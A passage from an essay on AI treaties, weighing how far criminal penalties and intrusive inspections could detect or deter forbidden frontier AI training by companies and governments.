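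An agreement could be useful without catching every violation. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut total effort in frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. The figure is speculative, but most companies and researchers would probably obey the law, and those who didn't would have trouble raising money. This argument is much weaker for a government running a secret project, since it can fund the work and protect the people who do it.

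The fourth premise is therefore partly true of AI under a treaty with intrusive inspections. Inspectors who could read the code and talk to the staff would have a fair chance of noticing a large forbidden training run on a declared cluster. They would probably miss small-scale research on better methods, and a hidden data centre could escape them entirely. Under deterrence alone, the premise fails for large safety projects, because a rival can see the cluster but has only the other government's word for what it is being used for.
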